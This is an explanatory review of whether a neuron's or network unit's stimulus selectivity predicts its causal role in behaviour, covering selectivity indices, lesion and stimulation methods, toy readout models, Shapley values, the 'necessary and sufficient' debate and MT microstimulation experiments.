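# Does a Unit's Selectivity Predict Its Causal Importance? Evidence from Brains and Neural Networks

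## Selectivity, causal importance and how each is measured

A neuron is selective when it responds more strongly to some stimuli than to others. Some neurons in the primate visual cortex fire when the animal sees a face but hardly at all when it sees fruit or tools, and others fire for leftward but not rightward motion. Artificial neural networks that learn to recognize images develop units with similar preferences. Researchers in both fields have often taken a unit's preference as a clue to its function, so that a neuron that fires to faces presumably helps the animal recognize faces. This inference may be wrong, and more recording cannot test it. Testing it requires an intervention, in which an experimenter changes the unit's activity and measures the effect on behaviour.

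Suppose a neuron in a monkey's temporal lobe fires 10 spikes per second on average to pictures of faces and none to pictures of objects, and a unit in an image-recognition network likewise responds to faces but not to objects. If an experimenter silences the neuron or the unit, the monkey or network may start to confuse faces with other things, or it may behave exactly as before. *Selectivity* is how much more a unit responds to some stimuli than to others. *Causal importance* is how much a stated behaviour changes when the unit's activity changes. The question is how well selectivity predicts causal importance.

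### The brain areas and the networks

Primate visual cortex has more than 30 distinct areas, according to *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation experiments (Cicmil and Krug, 2015). Signals from the eyes arrive mainly at the primary visual cortex, V1, and pass from there to areas with more specialized responses. Much of the evidence about selectivity and behaviour comes from two of these later areas.

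The middle temporal area (MT), also called V5, is a small visual area. *A simpler primate brain*, a review of the marmoset visual system, puts it at about 13 square millimetres in each hemisphere, or 6.5% of the size of V1, and describes the dense myelin (the fatty sheath around nerve fibres) that distinguishes it from its surroundings. Most MT neurons have a preferred direction of motion. Each fires most when something moves in that direction within its receptive field, the patch of the visual scene to which it responds, and fires less for the opposite direction. Neighbouring neurons tend to share a preferred direction, which matters a great deal for experiments that cannot target one cell at a time. In the usual test of motion perception, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some percentage of which drift together while the rest move at random, and reports the overall direction with an eye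 movement. Lowering the percentage makes the task harder.

The other region is inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the primate pathway for recognizing objects. It is much larger than MT, and its neurons respond to complex shapes. It contains the face patches, regions that respond more to faces than to other objects and that researchers find with functional MRI, a brain-imaging method. Two of these patches recur in the literature, the middle lateral patch (ML) and the anterior medial patch (AM), which lies further forward. In *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) used electrodes to map what was probably ML in two macaques. They found a cluster of face neurons measuring about 3 by 4 millimetres in a deep fold of the temporal lobe.

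An artificial network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the activities of units in the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and in many designs outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right label for most images. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, the same small filter operates at every position of the picture and produces a map of values. Researchers call this map a channel or feature map and generally treat it as one unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied three networks typical of the field: a small one with two hidden layers for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for tiny photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs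 in a thousand classes. Language models contain the same basic kind of unit and recompute its activity for each word or word fragment.

There is some basis for comparing brains with artificial neural networks. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a review of methods common to both, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out that early units in image networks respond to edges, as neurons in early visual cortex do, and that later units respond to textures and then to whole objects, although nobody programmed these preferences by hand.

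### Measuring a preference

To find a neuron's preferred stimulus, an experimenter shows the animal many stimuli and counts the spikes that follow each one. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed macaques 1,525 photographs of human faces and 1,392 of other objects, each for 150 milliseconds, while the animals did nothing but look at the centre of the screen. When the stimuli vary along a scale, as directions of motion do, plotting the average response against position on the scale gives a tuning curve, whose peak marks the preferred stimulus. For a face neuron there is no obvious scale, so the experimenter compares responses to different categories. In either case, the preferred stimulus is only the best of those the experimenter tried. In artificial networks, a program can get around this limit by adjusting an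 image step by step until it drives the chosen unit as strongly as possible.

Morcos and colleagues borrowed a standard measure from neuroscience to put a number on the preference. Take the unit's mean response to each class, pick the class with the highest mean, and compare it with the mean response to all the others:

$$\text{selectivity index} = \frac{\mu_{\text{preferred}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{preferred}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

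A unit that fires 10 to faces and 0 to objects scores (10 − 0)/(10 + 0) = 1.0, and one that fires 6 to faces and 4 to objects scores (6 − 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.2. A score of 0 means the average response is the same for every class. Morcos and colleagues first averaged a feature map's activity over all positions.

Work on face neurons uses a version with fixed categories, (faces − objects) / (faces + objects), so a unit that prefers objects gets a negative score. A common cut-off is one third, which corresponds to a response twice as strong for faces as for objects. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* applies this cut-off to artificial units, tested on 50 face images and 50 object images. The responses here are changes from a baseline, so they can be negative, in which case the fraction stops making sense. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*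 therefore sets the index to 1 when faces raise a neuron's firing above baseline and objects push it below, and to −1 in the reverse case.

One limitation of the index is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the class. Another limitation is that the score depends on the number of classes. A unit that responds equally to two classes out of a thousand, and to nothing else, scores above 0.99, because the response to the second class is averaged with 998 zeros. With ten classes, the same pattern scores 0.8.

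People also confuse the index with two other quantities, the simpler of which is the mean response to a class, or how strongly the unit fires. A unit that fires 0.1 spikes to faces and none to everything else has the maximum index of 1.0 but hardly any output. A unit that fires 60 spikes to faces and 40 to everything else has an index of only 0.2, but later stages can use the difference of 20 spikes.

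The other is discriminability, which is how well the responses separate two stimuli or categories once their variability counts. The usual measure is *d′* ("d-prime"), the difference between the two means divided by a typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the responses to each stimulus or category. Suppose the unit with a mean response of 10 to faces responds with 20 to half of them and 0 to the other half, and always with 0 to objects. Its standard deviation for faces is then 10, and its *d′* is about 1.4. If the unit with means of 6 and 4 is very steady, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each category, its *d′* is 4. The second unit therefore distinguishes faces from objects much better, despite its far lower selectivity index.

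Papers define σ differently. *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* compares responses to single face images and uses the variation across repetitions of the same image, so σ reflects noise in the brain. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* averages over repetitions first and uses the spread across different images, so σ reflects how much a unit's response varies within a category. Thresholds also differ. Afraz and colleagues counted a site as a face detector only if its *d′* was above 1. Shi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2, and even then only 54.5% of 310 cells in ML and 51.6% of 153 in AM qualified. "Face neuron" can therefore refer to rather different populations in different papers.

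A *d′* for faces against objects also describes only that contrast. Across 353 recording sites in IT, Afraz and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.25) between how well a site separated faces from objects and how well it separated male from female faces. Shi and colleagues found that the features that face cells respond to change abruptly about 100 milliseconds after a face appears, so a cell's measured tuning depends partly on when the experimenter counts its spikes.

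### Necessary, sufficient, dispensable

All of these measures are observational correlations between stimulus and activity, and Cicmil and Krug warn that some neurons might only reflect information that later stages never use. Claims about causal importance come in a few forms, and different interventions test them.

A unit is *necessary* for a behaviour if silencing only that unit makes the behaviour fail or get worse. It is *dispensable* if silencing it leaves the measured behaviour unchanged. A unit is *sufficient* if activating it produces or biases the behaviour under stated background conditions. Testing sufficiency therefore requires an experiment that adds activity. A unit can be both sufficient and dispensable when there is *redundancy*, meaning that several units carry the same signal and the others compensate for the loss of any one.

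The background conditions in the definition of sufficiency matter. In most stimulation experiments on MT and IT, the monkey is already judging a picture or moving dots when the current arrives, and the experiment tests whether the current biases that judgement. Stimulating the same areas without a picture has much less effect. Cicmil and Krug report that monkeys need thousands of training trials before they reliably notice weak stimulation of visual areas beyond V1.

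Whether a unit counts as dispensable also depends on which behaviour the experimenter measured and how finely. Suppose a network sorts images into a thousand equally common classes, and removing one unit makes it misclassify every image of one class but doesn't affect the others. Overall accuracy falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the unit would seem dispensable to someone who looked only at the average, even though the network can't recognise that class without it.

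### The tools and their reach

The oldest method is the lesion, the removal or destruction of tissue. A lesion can range from a few millimetres of cortex to an entire fold. Lesions are irreversible, their results vary between individuals, and the brain may reorganize afterwards and hide the original loss.

Drugs can silence a region temporarily. Muscimol mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter and stops neurons from firing for hours. Afraz and colleagues estimated that one microlitre silences a region about 3 millimetres across. *A Focal Inactivation and Computational Study of Ventrolateral Periaqueductal Gray* cites measurements in which detectable suppression stayed within a radius of 2 millimetres over two and a half hours. The drug blocks a region's output more completely than its input. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues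 (2026) injected it into MT and the neighbouring area V4. Spiking fell to zero, but weaker electrical signals reflecting input from other areas persisted.

Experimenters can suppress firing faster with light. They inject a virus that makes neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then shine a laser on them through an optical fibre. Afraz and colleagues estimated that the suppression reached about 1 millimetre. They were able to switch it on for 200 milliseconds in randomly chosen trials, so they could compare suppressed and unsuppressed trials seconds or minutes apart. At the typical site the laser removed only a third of the spikes that a picture evoked, so a small behavioural effect with this method may understate what full silencing would do.

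Microstimulation instead makes neurons fire, by passing a small current through a nearby electrode tip. A rule of thumb in *Mapping Horizontal Spread of Activity in Monkey Motor Cortex* gives the radius of direct activation as 124 micrometres at 20 microamperes and 249 micrometres at 80. Other estimates are larger. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* cites early work that put the reach at up to 400 micrometres for a single pulse of 40 microamperes. *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination* (Jiang, Pancrazio and Smith, 2026) describes how the current excites axons, the long output fibres of neurons, near the tip. The impulses travel back to cell bodies scattered through the surrounding tissue, so the active cells do not form a neat ball. Those neurons then excite others through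 their normal connections.

Many neurons lie within these distances. *Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors* uses a density of 150,000 neurons per cubic millimetre for V1 in several species, including macaques. At that density, a ball with a radius of 124 micrometres holds about 1,200 neurons, and a ball 1 millimetre across holds nearly 80,000. V1 is unusually dense, so the figures for MT and IT are probably lower. *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* reports that V1 in an owl monkey had about 159,000 neurons under each square millimetre of surface, compared with an average of 106,000 for the whole cortex. At that average, a muscimol injection 3 millimetres across covers about 750,000 neurons.

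Artificial networks are far easier to work with. *Ablation* replaces a unit's activity with a fixed value, usually zero or the unit's own average, and leaves every other unit and all the weights in place. The experimenter can repeat this for each unit in turn, and can also set a unit's activity high to test sufficiency.

| Method | Effect | Approximate reach | Neurons or units within reach | What it can test |
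|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Permanent loss | Millimetres to a whole fold of cortex | Hundreds of thousands or more | Necessity |
| Muscimol | Silences firing for hours | 3 mm across | Hundreds of thousands | Necessity |
| Light-based suppression | Reduces firing for a fraction of a second | 1 mm across | Tens of thousands | Necessity |
| Microstimulation | Adds firing | 0.1 to 0.4 mm radius, plus scattered cells further away | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Sufficiency |
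| Ablation in a network | Fixes activity at a chosen value | One unit | One, or any chosen set | Necessity |

The cortical methods in the table thus act on groups of neighbouring neurons, so interpreting their results depends on the selectivity of the whole site. They can test selectivity only because neurons with similar preferences sit together in MT and in the face patches. If these neurons were scattered at random, each injection or pulse would affect neurons of every preference at once. *Long-term all-optical interrogation of cortical neurons in awake-behaving nonhuman primates* describes an exception, a laser method that activates one chosen neuron at a time in awake monkeys, but showing that a cell fires on command does not show that the animal's behaviour depends on it.

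Ablation is precise in networks, but its effect still depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average did more damage than fixing it at zero, and they used zero throughout. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also points out that removing a unit from a trained network tests whether that network now relies on it. Testing whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place requires changing the training.

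## Why a unit's tuning need not reveal its causal role

A unit affects behaviour only through the later stages that use its activity. Recording the unit shows what makes it fire, but not how much those stages depend on it. In a toy system of four units, A, B1 and B2 each fire 10 to faces and 0 to objects, so each has a selectivity index of 1.0. The fourth unit, C, fires 6 to faces and 4 to objects, so its index is 0.2. A later stage uses a fixed rule, which neuroscientists call a readout, to turn this activity into the answer "face" or "object". Each version of the rule below is a different "reader" of the same four units.

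### Three readers for the same four units

Reader 1 adds B1 and B2 and outputs "face" when the sum exceeds 5. A face produces a sum of 20 and an object a sum of 0, so the output is always correct. If an experimenter silences B1, a face still produces a sum of 10, and the output is still "face". If the experimenter silences both B units, the sum is always 0 and the system misses every face. Adding 10 to B1 when the input is an object changes the output to "face". Activity in B1 is therefore sufficient for the output "face" but not necessary.

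Reader 2 uses the same sum but a threshold of 15. Removing either B unit leaves a sum of only 10 on a face trial, which is below the threshold, so each unit is necessary. Adding 10 to either unit on an object trial also gives a sum of only 10, so neither is sufficient.

Reader 3's output depends only on C, the least selective unit. It multiplies C by 10 and outputs "face" when the result exceeds 50. Faces give 60 and objects give 40, so this reader is also always right.

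| Intervention | Reader 1: B1 + B2 > 5 | Reader 2: B1 + B2 > 15 | Reader 3: 10 × C > 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence A | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Silence B1 | No effect | Misses every face | No effect |
| Silence B1 and B2 | Misses every face | Misses every face | No effect |
| Silence C | No effect | No effect | Misses every face |
| Add 10 to B1 on an object trial | "Face" | "Object" | "Object" |
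| Add 10 to C on an object trial | "Object" | "Object" | "Face" |

Unit A never matters, although it has the same tuning as B1 and B2. All three readers are right on every ordinary trial, so someone who recorded all four units and watched the behaviour would still need the interventions to tell which reader the system had.

The effect of an intervention also depends on its size. On an object trial, adding 20 to B1, twice what any face evokes, would make reader 2 output "face" as well. A strong stimulating current may therefore make a site look sufficient even if its normal activity is not.

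Real circuits also seem to produce the same behaviour in different ways. *Lost in translation* (Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak, 2019) cites the circuit of about 30 neurons that drives rhythmic movements of the lobster's gut. The neurons can have different settings in different animals, or in one animal at different times, and still produce the same rhythm. If visual cortex is like this, a group of neurons with the same tuning in two monkeys could be necessary in one and dispensable in the other.

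### Readout weights

All three readers are *linear*: they multiply each unit's activity by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. If $r_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the sum is

$$S = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

and changing one unit's activity by $\Delta r_i$ changes the sum by

$$\Delta S = w_i \, \Delta r_i$$

Silencing a unit changes the answer only if it moves the sum across the threshold. Silencing B1 lowers the sum for a face by 10 under both reader 1 and reader 2. The sum was 15 above the threshold under reader 1 but only 5 above it under reader 2, so only reader 2's answer changes. Under reader 3, silencing C removes only 6 units of activity, but C has a weight of 10, so the sum falls by 60.

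Tuning determines how much activity silencing a unit removes, so silencing B1 has no effect on an object trial, when B1 is already silent. But tuning does not determine the unit's weight. A and B1 have the same tuning, but under reader 1 their weights are 0 and 1, respectively.

In an artificial network, a single unit sends its output to many units in the next layer, each of which has its own weight for it. The formula gives the exact change in each of those units' summed input. Further downstream, the effect depends on which units the change switches on or off, and this varies from image to image. Experimenters can look up every weight in such a network, which they can't do in a monkey's brain.

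Work on *pruning*, the removal of units to make networks smaller, offers some evidence about what besides tuning makes a unit important. Barrett and colleagues report that the sum of the absolute values of a feature map's weights is one of the best indicators of its importance, and they suggest that the magnitude of the map's output may be decisive. That would fit the formula, since silencing a unit with a large output removes more activity.

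One objection is that the readers in the example are arbitrary, whereas evolution or training should favour readers that put weight on informative units. If so, tuning might predict weight after all. But the best weight depends on more than the selectivity index. For a linear reader of units with independent noise, the weights that best separate faces from objects are proportional to

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{face}} - \mu_{\text{object}}}{\sigma^2}$$

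where $\sigma^2$ is the unit's variance, averaged over the two categories. Give B1 and C the variability of their counterparts in the earlier *d′* example. B1, which fires either 20 or 0 to a face, has an average variance of 50, and the formula gives 10/50 = 0.2. The steady C gets 2/0.25 = 8, or 40 times as much. A well-designed reader would rely mainly on the unit with the lower index. Training may also stop well short of the best reader, since a system that already answers correctly with B1 and B2 has little reason to use A.

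*What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on auditory cortex, describes an experiment in which monkeys had to categorize sounds while experimenters applied electric current to one of two areas beyond the primary auditory cortex. The current biased choices towards the category that matched the site's preferred frequency in one area but not in the other. Later stages may have given the second area little weight in this task, although the current may also have activated its neurons less effectively.

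Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complain that many methods for studying artificial networks show what a single unit responds to without testing whether that property has any effect on the network. They think striking images of a unit's preferred input make this problem worse, because such images can feel like an explanation of what the unit does.

### Untuned units and shared noise

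A unit with no preference can still improve a reader. Suppose C is noisy, with a standard deviation of 2 around its means of 6 and 4. A reader that uses only C, with a threshold of 5, has a *d′* of 1 and is wrong on about 31% of trials if the noise follows a bell curve. Add a unit U with an average response of 10 to both faces and objects. Its selectivity index is 0, and its activity alone cannot distinguish the categories. Suppose also that U has the same standard deviation as C and that the two fluctuate together with a correlation of 0.8, as neurons with common inputs often fluctuate together.

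When U is above its average, C is probably above its own average too, for reasons unrelated to the picture. A reader can correct for this by subtracting 0.8 × U from C. The difference between faces and objects is still 2, but the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.2. In general, the best such correction for a correlation of ρ gives

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{face}} - \mu_{\text{object}}}{\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

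which here is about 1.67, and the error rate falls to about 20%. With a correlation of 0, U would be useless.

Silencing U in this system does more harm than losing the noise correction alone. The reader's threshold is now −3 because the reader normally subtracts about 8 on every trial. With U at zero, the sum is almost always above the threshold, so the system answers "face" to nearly everything. Fixing U at its average of 10 removes only the noise correction and brings the error rate back to 31%. An experimenter who silences untuned neurons in cortex would see the effects of the lost correction and the shifted sum mixed together.

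An experimenter who records only from clearly tuned neurons would miss U. Barrett and colleagues point out that such neurons are relatively uncommon, and that neurons with ambiguous tuning often carry a lot of information about the task, especially as a group. Whether the animal uses that information again depends on the weights. Shared noise can also make an unused neuron look important. If A fluctuated together with B1, A would tend to fire more on trials that ended in the answer "face" (a correlation called choice probability), even though no reader uses A.

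### Scoring one unit at a time

The simplest way to score a unit's importance is to remove it and measure how much performance falls, where performance is the fraction of faces that the system recognizes. B1 scores 0 under reader 1 and 1 under reader 2. A also scores 0 under reader 1, although B1 can produce the answer "face" by itself and A can't.

B1 and B2 carry identical signals under both readers, but they are redundant only under reader 1, where the system can lose either one without harm. Measuring the information in their activity would therefore not reveal whether the system needs both.

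Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, argue that we learn little about most practical networks by removing single neurons, because these networks have far more units than they need. They instead rank the neurons and remove more and more of them. They also cite evidence that removing a pair often does more damage than the two separate removals combined, as happens under reader 1. But with cumulative removal, each unit's apparent effect depends on when it is removed. Under reader 1, either B unit seems unimportant if removed first but indispensable if removed second.

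The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, deals with this by averaging over every possible order. Start with all units silent and switch them on one at a time. A unit's contribution in that order is the improvement when it comes on. Its Shapley value is the average contribution over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P)\right]$$

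Here $n$ is the number of units, $P$ is the set of units already active when unit $i$ is added, and $v$ gives the performance when only the units in a given set are active.

B1 comes before B2 in 12 of the 24 possible orders of the four original units. Under reader 1, B1 contributes 1 when it comes before B2, because it is enough by itself, and 0 when it comes after. Under reader 2, these values are swapped. B1's average contribution is therefore one half under both readers.

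| Unit and reader | Loss when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| B1, reader 1 | 0 | ½ |
| B1, reader 2 | 1 | ½ |
| C, reader 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A, any reader | 0 | 0 |

B1 thus has a positive Shapley value under reader 1, even though removing it alone causes no loss. The Shapley values also add up to the performance of the whole system, whereas the single-removal scores of B1 and B2 add up to 0 under reader 1 and to 2 under reader 2. But the Shapley value does not show whether the system would still work without B1. For that, one can subtract the sum of the B units' separate losses from the loss when both are removed. The result is 1 − 0 = 1 under reader 1 and 1 − 2 = −1 under reader 2, so a positive number suggests backup and a negative one suggests joint dependence.

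Shapley values are also hard to compute. Four units have only 16 subsets to test, but a hundred have about 10³⁰, so researchers have to estimate the average from a sample of orders. Many of those tests silence most of the system, and performance then may be a poor guide to how the intact system works. Researchers also can't silence arbitrary subsets of neurons in cortex.

### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

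Neuroscientists often summarize silencing and stimulation experiments by calling a group of neurons "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour. These words have a stricter meaning in logic, where a single exception makes a claim of necessity or sufficiency false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a locked door. If the statement "if I opened the door, I used the key" is true, then using the key is necessary for opening the door, and opening the door is sufficient for concluding that I used the key.

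Ordinary causes rarely meet this standard. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagined experts who blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, since it needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right place. Mackie called it an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. If K is the cause and P the result, then "(K and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, where X stands for the other conditions K needs, which are not sufficient without K, and Y for all the other ways to get P.

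B1 is an INUS condition of the answer "face" under reader 1. It needs an intact reader to produce that answer, and B2 with an intact reader would produce it equally well. One could also treat the intact reader as part of what Mackie called the *causal field*, the background within which someone looks for a cause. B1 is then sufficient by itself. Mackie thought it generally arbitrary whether a feature counts as a condition or as part of the field, so a claim that some neurons are sufficient is incomplete without a statement of what the experimenter took for granted.

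Mackie also discussed a firing squad that kills a man with two bullets through the heart at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither was necessary, and people hesitate to say that either one caused the death. B1 and B2 are in the same position whenever reader 1 gets a face. Stimulating B1 on an object trial shows that it can cause the answer "face", but this does not make it *the* cause when the system is given a real face.

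Nachev and colleagues apply Mackie's idea to whole networks. They argue that each unit in a large artificial network is an INUS condition, and that damage grows roughly with the number of units lost and does not necessarily depend on which ones they are. They expect the same of brains. Their argument is about large networks in general and need not hold for every network or task. Under reader 3, for example, the damage depends only on which unit is lost.

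Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) attack the phrase "necessary and sufficient" most directly, in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*. Nature's editorial *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018) summarizes their case and reports that the phrase appears in some 3,500 papers a year. For example, the fruit-fly retina needs other genes besides *eyeless* to develop, yet biologists often describe *eyeless* as necessary and sufficient for its development. Yoshihara and Yoshihara prefer "indispensable and inducing".

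Yoshihara and Yoshihara think the phrase "necessary and sufficient" has also led research astray. *The command neuron concept* proposed that a command neuron, a cell that triggers a whole behaviour, should be both necessary and sufficient for starting it. Few cells meet this standard, and even the Mauthner cell, which drives a fast escape reflex in fish and amphibians, does not. Yoshihara and Yoshihara argue that such failures have made people doubt that command neurons exist at all. B1 would fail the same test under reader 1.

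Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, defend calling genes "necessary" or "sufficient". They write that geneticists have used the two words for about 70 years as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one that removes a gene's function and one that adds it. A gene can pass one test and fail the other without contradiction. They argue that no biologist who calls a gene sufficient means it would work in a test tube of water, and that replacing "sufficient" with "inducing" only swaps one shorthand for another.

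They concede that the phrase is more ambiguous in neuroscience. Genetic experiments remove and add the same gene, but when experiments silence and activate a population of neurons, different cells within it may produce the two effects. They note that even for a single pair of neurons that controls feeding in fruit flies, one could argue that activating one cell is enough to start feeding, while both must be inhibited to stop it. Reader 1 shows the same pattern. They propose calling such neurons necessary and also sufficient "as a population". That seems right for the brain, where most methods act on thousands of cells, and it means we can infer little about any one cell from the result.

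Anderson and Sternberg also answer the objection that necessity can be trivial. A car needs petrol to run, but filling a half-full tank doesn't make it go faster, while pressing the accelerator does. They call the petrol's role permissive and the accelerator's instructive, and experimenters can distinguish the two only by adding activity. Neurons that merely keep an animal awake would be necessary for recognizing faces, but their role would be permissive.

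Both sides agree that failing to show that cells are necessary proves little, because other cells may compensate. Anderson and Sternberg cite cases in which rapid, reversible silencing impaired a behaviour that had survived a permanent lesion of the same structure. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that memory retrieval does not need it, yet activating it was sufficient for retrieval. The paper concludes that a region is dispensable only under a defined set of conditions.

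Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, accepts that tests of necessity and sufficiency are legitimate in principle but denies that they explain behaviour. An experimenter who activates a circuit and evokes a behaviour has shown that the activation was enough, given everything else going on in the animal, but not that the animal normally produces the behaviour that way. Grace Lindsay makes the related point in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study...* that chemicals that adjust how circuits work can differ between two experiments, so the same stimulation may succeed in one and fail in the other.

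The toy system partly supports this criticism. Suppose an experimenter finds that adding 10 to B1 produces "face" and that silencing B1 has no effect. Any threshold from 0 to just under 10 on the sum of B1 and B2 would give these results, so the results do not identify the rule. But they do rule out readers 2 and 3, which recording alone could not have done.

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a cause is. In *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience*, Barack, Miller and colleagues (2022) consider an animal that has learned to fear a sound. Many neuroscientists would say that the amygdala causes the fearful behaviour and the ear does not. They mean *causal production*, which picks out the events most integral to the effect. Under the broader notion of *causal dependence*, anything that influences the behaviour is a cause, including the ear. Barack and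 colleagues ask researchers to state which sense they mean.

A unit is causally important for a task if the task depends on it, so the cells of the retina are extremely important for recognizing faces, although none of them responds selectively to faces. A researcher asking which cells produce face recognition would want a more specific effect, such as a loss of face recognition that spares object recognition. Even that may not show where the function is carried out, because silencing one area can disrupt a distant area that depends on its input (diaschisis). Barack and colleagues therefore recommend combining interventions with other evidence, including recordings.

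## Stimulating direction-selective neurons in motion area MT

Experimenters can stimulate MT neurons whose preferred direction is known and test whether an animal's decisions shift towards that direction. Neurons that share a preferred direction form columns perpendicular to the cortical surface, so a weak current can add spikes mostly to cells that prefer, say, upward motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes an experiment of this kind, and other researchers have since adapted the method for many visual areas.

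### The moving-dot task

The experimenter lowers an electrode into MT and records from the small group of neurons near its tip to find their receptive field, preferred direction and preferred speed. The same electrode later delivers the current. The dots appear in a circular window over the receptive field and move at the preferred speed, in either the preferred direction or the opposite (*null*) direction.

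Each dot lasts only a moment before another replaces it. For some dots, the replacement appears a fixed distance away in the chosen direction, and for the rest, it appears at a random place. The percentage of dots that move together is the *coherence*.

On each trial, the monkey looks at a central point while the dots are visible for a second or two. The dots and the point then disappear, two small lights come on, and the monkey reports which way it thinks the dots moved by looking at the light in that direction. On a random half of the trials, the experimenter passes 10-microampere pulses through the electrode, 200 per second, for as long as the dots are visible. The monkey earns a drink for reporting the dots' direction correctly, and Cicmil and Krug note that this rule is the same with and without the current. A monkey that follows the current when it conflicts with the dots therefore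 loses rewards.

To measure the effect, the experimenter counts coherence as positive for motion in the preferred direction and negative for motion in the null direction. Plotting the share of "preferred" choices against coherence gives an S-shaped *psychometric curve*. If the current acts like extra motion in the preferred direction, the curve should move to the left without changing shape. A simple way to write this is

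$$P(\text{preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(c \,+\, b \,+\, \Delta s)}}$$

where $c$ is the coherence, $k$ sets how steep the curve is, $b$ is any bias the monkey already has, and $s$ is 1 on trials with current and 0 on the others. The shift $\Delta$ then expresses the effect of the current in percent coherent dots. If $\Delta$ is 10, dots that move in the null direction at 5% coherence lead to the same choices with the current on as dots that move in the preferred direction at 5% do with it off.

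### Results at 62 sites

Newsome and colleagues report that the current shifted the curve significantly at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys (18 of 38 in one, 9 of 16 in another and 3 of 8 in the third). At 29 of these 30, the shift was towards the preferred direction. If the current did nothing, about three of the 62 sites would have passed the 5% significance threshold by chance, and those shifts should have gone in either direction.

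In one experiment, the current had the same effect as adding 7.7% coherent dots, and the monkey made 43 more preferred choices with it than without it. In another, the current had the same effect as adding 20.1%, and the monkey made 118 more preferred choices. These effects are large for this task, since one monkey needed a coherence of only 6.1% to be right 82% of the time in a recording session without stimulation.

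Newsome and colleagues think the current very likely changed the motion signal, rather than the command to move the eyes towards one of the lights. One reason is that the receptive fields and preferred directions varied widely from site to site, so the eye movement that reported the preferred direction varied too. Another is that the current stopped when the lights appeared.

Two controls suggest that the effect depended on neurons near the electrode. In one penetration, the neurons' preferred direction reversed abruptly as the electrode advanced. Stimulating on either side of the reversal, at sites only 250 micrometres apart, biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. A general effect of the current, such as distraction or a habit of choosing one light, could not explain these opposite biases. In the other control, the dots appeared outside the stimulated neurons' receptive field,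 and the effect became much weaker or disappeared. The monkey's decisions seem to have depended mainly on neurons whose receptive fields contained the dots.

### How the extra activity enters the decision

A shift in choices could mean that the current takes over the decision on some trials and has no effect on the others, or that it adds a little evidence on every trial. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, distinguished these possibilities by letting two monkeys answer whenever they were ready. Their analysis covers the 15 of 20 sites where the current biased choices towards the preferred direction.

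Even at these sites, the monkeys chose the null direction on about a third of the stimulated trials. On those trials, one monkey took an average of 44 milliseconds longer to answer than it did without the current, and the other took 58 milliseconds longer. When they chose the preferred direction, they were 39 and 37 milliseconds faster. So the current affected the decision even when the monkey chose the null direction.

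Ditterich and colleagues estimated from the monkeys' choices that the current had the same effect as 13.7% coherent dots in one monkey and 27.7% in the other. They also made the estimate from response times alone and got 11.6% and 17.4%. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.97 across the 15 sites.

Ditterich and colleagues explain these results with two running totals. For a choice between up and down, one total adds the activity of neurons that prefer upward motion and subtracts the activity of neurons that prefer downward motion. The other total does the reverse. The total that reaches a fixed threshold first determines both the answer and the time it takes. Neurons that prefer upward motion have a positive readout weight in one total and a negative weight in the other, so stimulating them makes "up" answers faster and "down" answers slower.

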